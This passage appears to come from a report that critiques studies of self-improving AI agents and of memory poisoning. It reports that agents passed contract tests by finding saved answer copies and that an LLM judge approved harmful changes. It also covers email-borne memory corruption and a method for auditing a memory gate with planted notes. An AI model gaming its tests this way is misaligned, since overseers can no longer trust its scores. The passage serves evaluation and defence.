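The judge had approved all six changes that made test results worse, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. If it approved one change per round, about one approval in eight was harmful, but Wahi doesn't give the number of approvals. Some of the smaller declines may have been due to chance, because most test sets had fewer than 20 cases. The count of 13 somewhat overstates how well the safeguards worked, since Wahi reports that the system had adopted the placeholder prompt and a person discovered it.

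Some agents passed all 47 contract tests because they had found saved copies of the answers. In a clean environment, the same system passed 32 (68.1%). One of the 47 tests was impossible by accident, because its reference answer called a full stop in a standard introduction a serious violation. Wahi now adds impossible tests on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't help much. The judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 25 of 54 software folders with the original prompt, and for 23 to 25 after each of four rewrites. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the score instead of after it raised this to 28. Wahi emphasises the five-folder gain over the previous round, but the gain over the original prompt was only three and could be chance. People had scored only 15 of the folders, and a model calibrated on their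 scores had labelled the rest.

All the models came from one family, and Wahi collected the failures while pursuing other work, so the paper can't show how common each kind of failure is. The most important safeguard would also be hard to copy for agent memory. Wahi's system can test a changed prompt within minutes and undo the change, but a bad memory may have no visible effect until its subject comes up weeks later.

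### Corruption that nobody counts

Microsoft counted only links that passed through email, so its count leaves out links that people found only on web pages, false memories that came from documents, and agents' own mistakes. Users who receive a biased recommendation will often not suspect the assistant's memory, so they may not report it. A small number of known incidents could therefore mean either that protections work well or that corruption is going undetected.

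Companies also choose what to publish, and some have products to sell. Unit 42's report recommends several of Palo Alto Networks' own products. Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce some earlier attacks on Copilot, but does not say how many it tried or how many still worked. Researchers, too, are less likely to publish failed demonstrations than successful ones.

An operator could estimate how many corrupted items the gate misses by planting known examples. Suppose the operator adds 100 false notes to a copy of a memory store and the gate flags 80 of them. If reviewers also confirm 40 of its flags on the original notes, the store probably held about 40/0.8 = 50 corrupted notes, ten of which the gate missed. The planted notes have to resemble the real corruption. If they all contain obvious commands while the store's real problem is outdated facts, the test will overstate the gate's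 recall and the estimate of missed notes will be too low.
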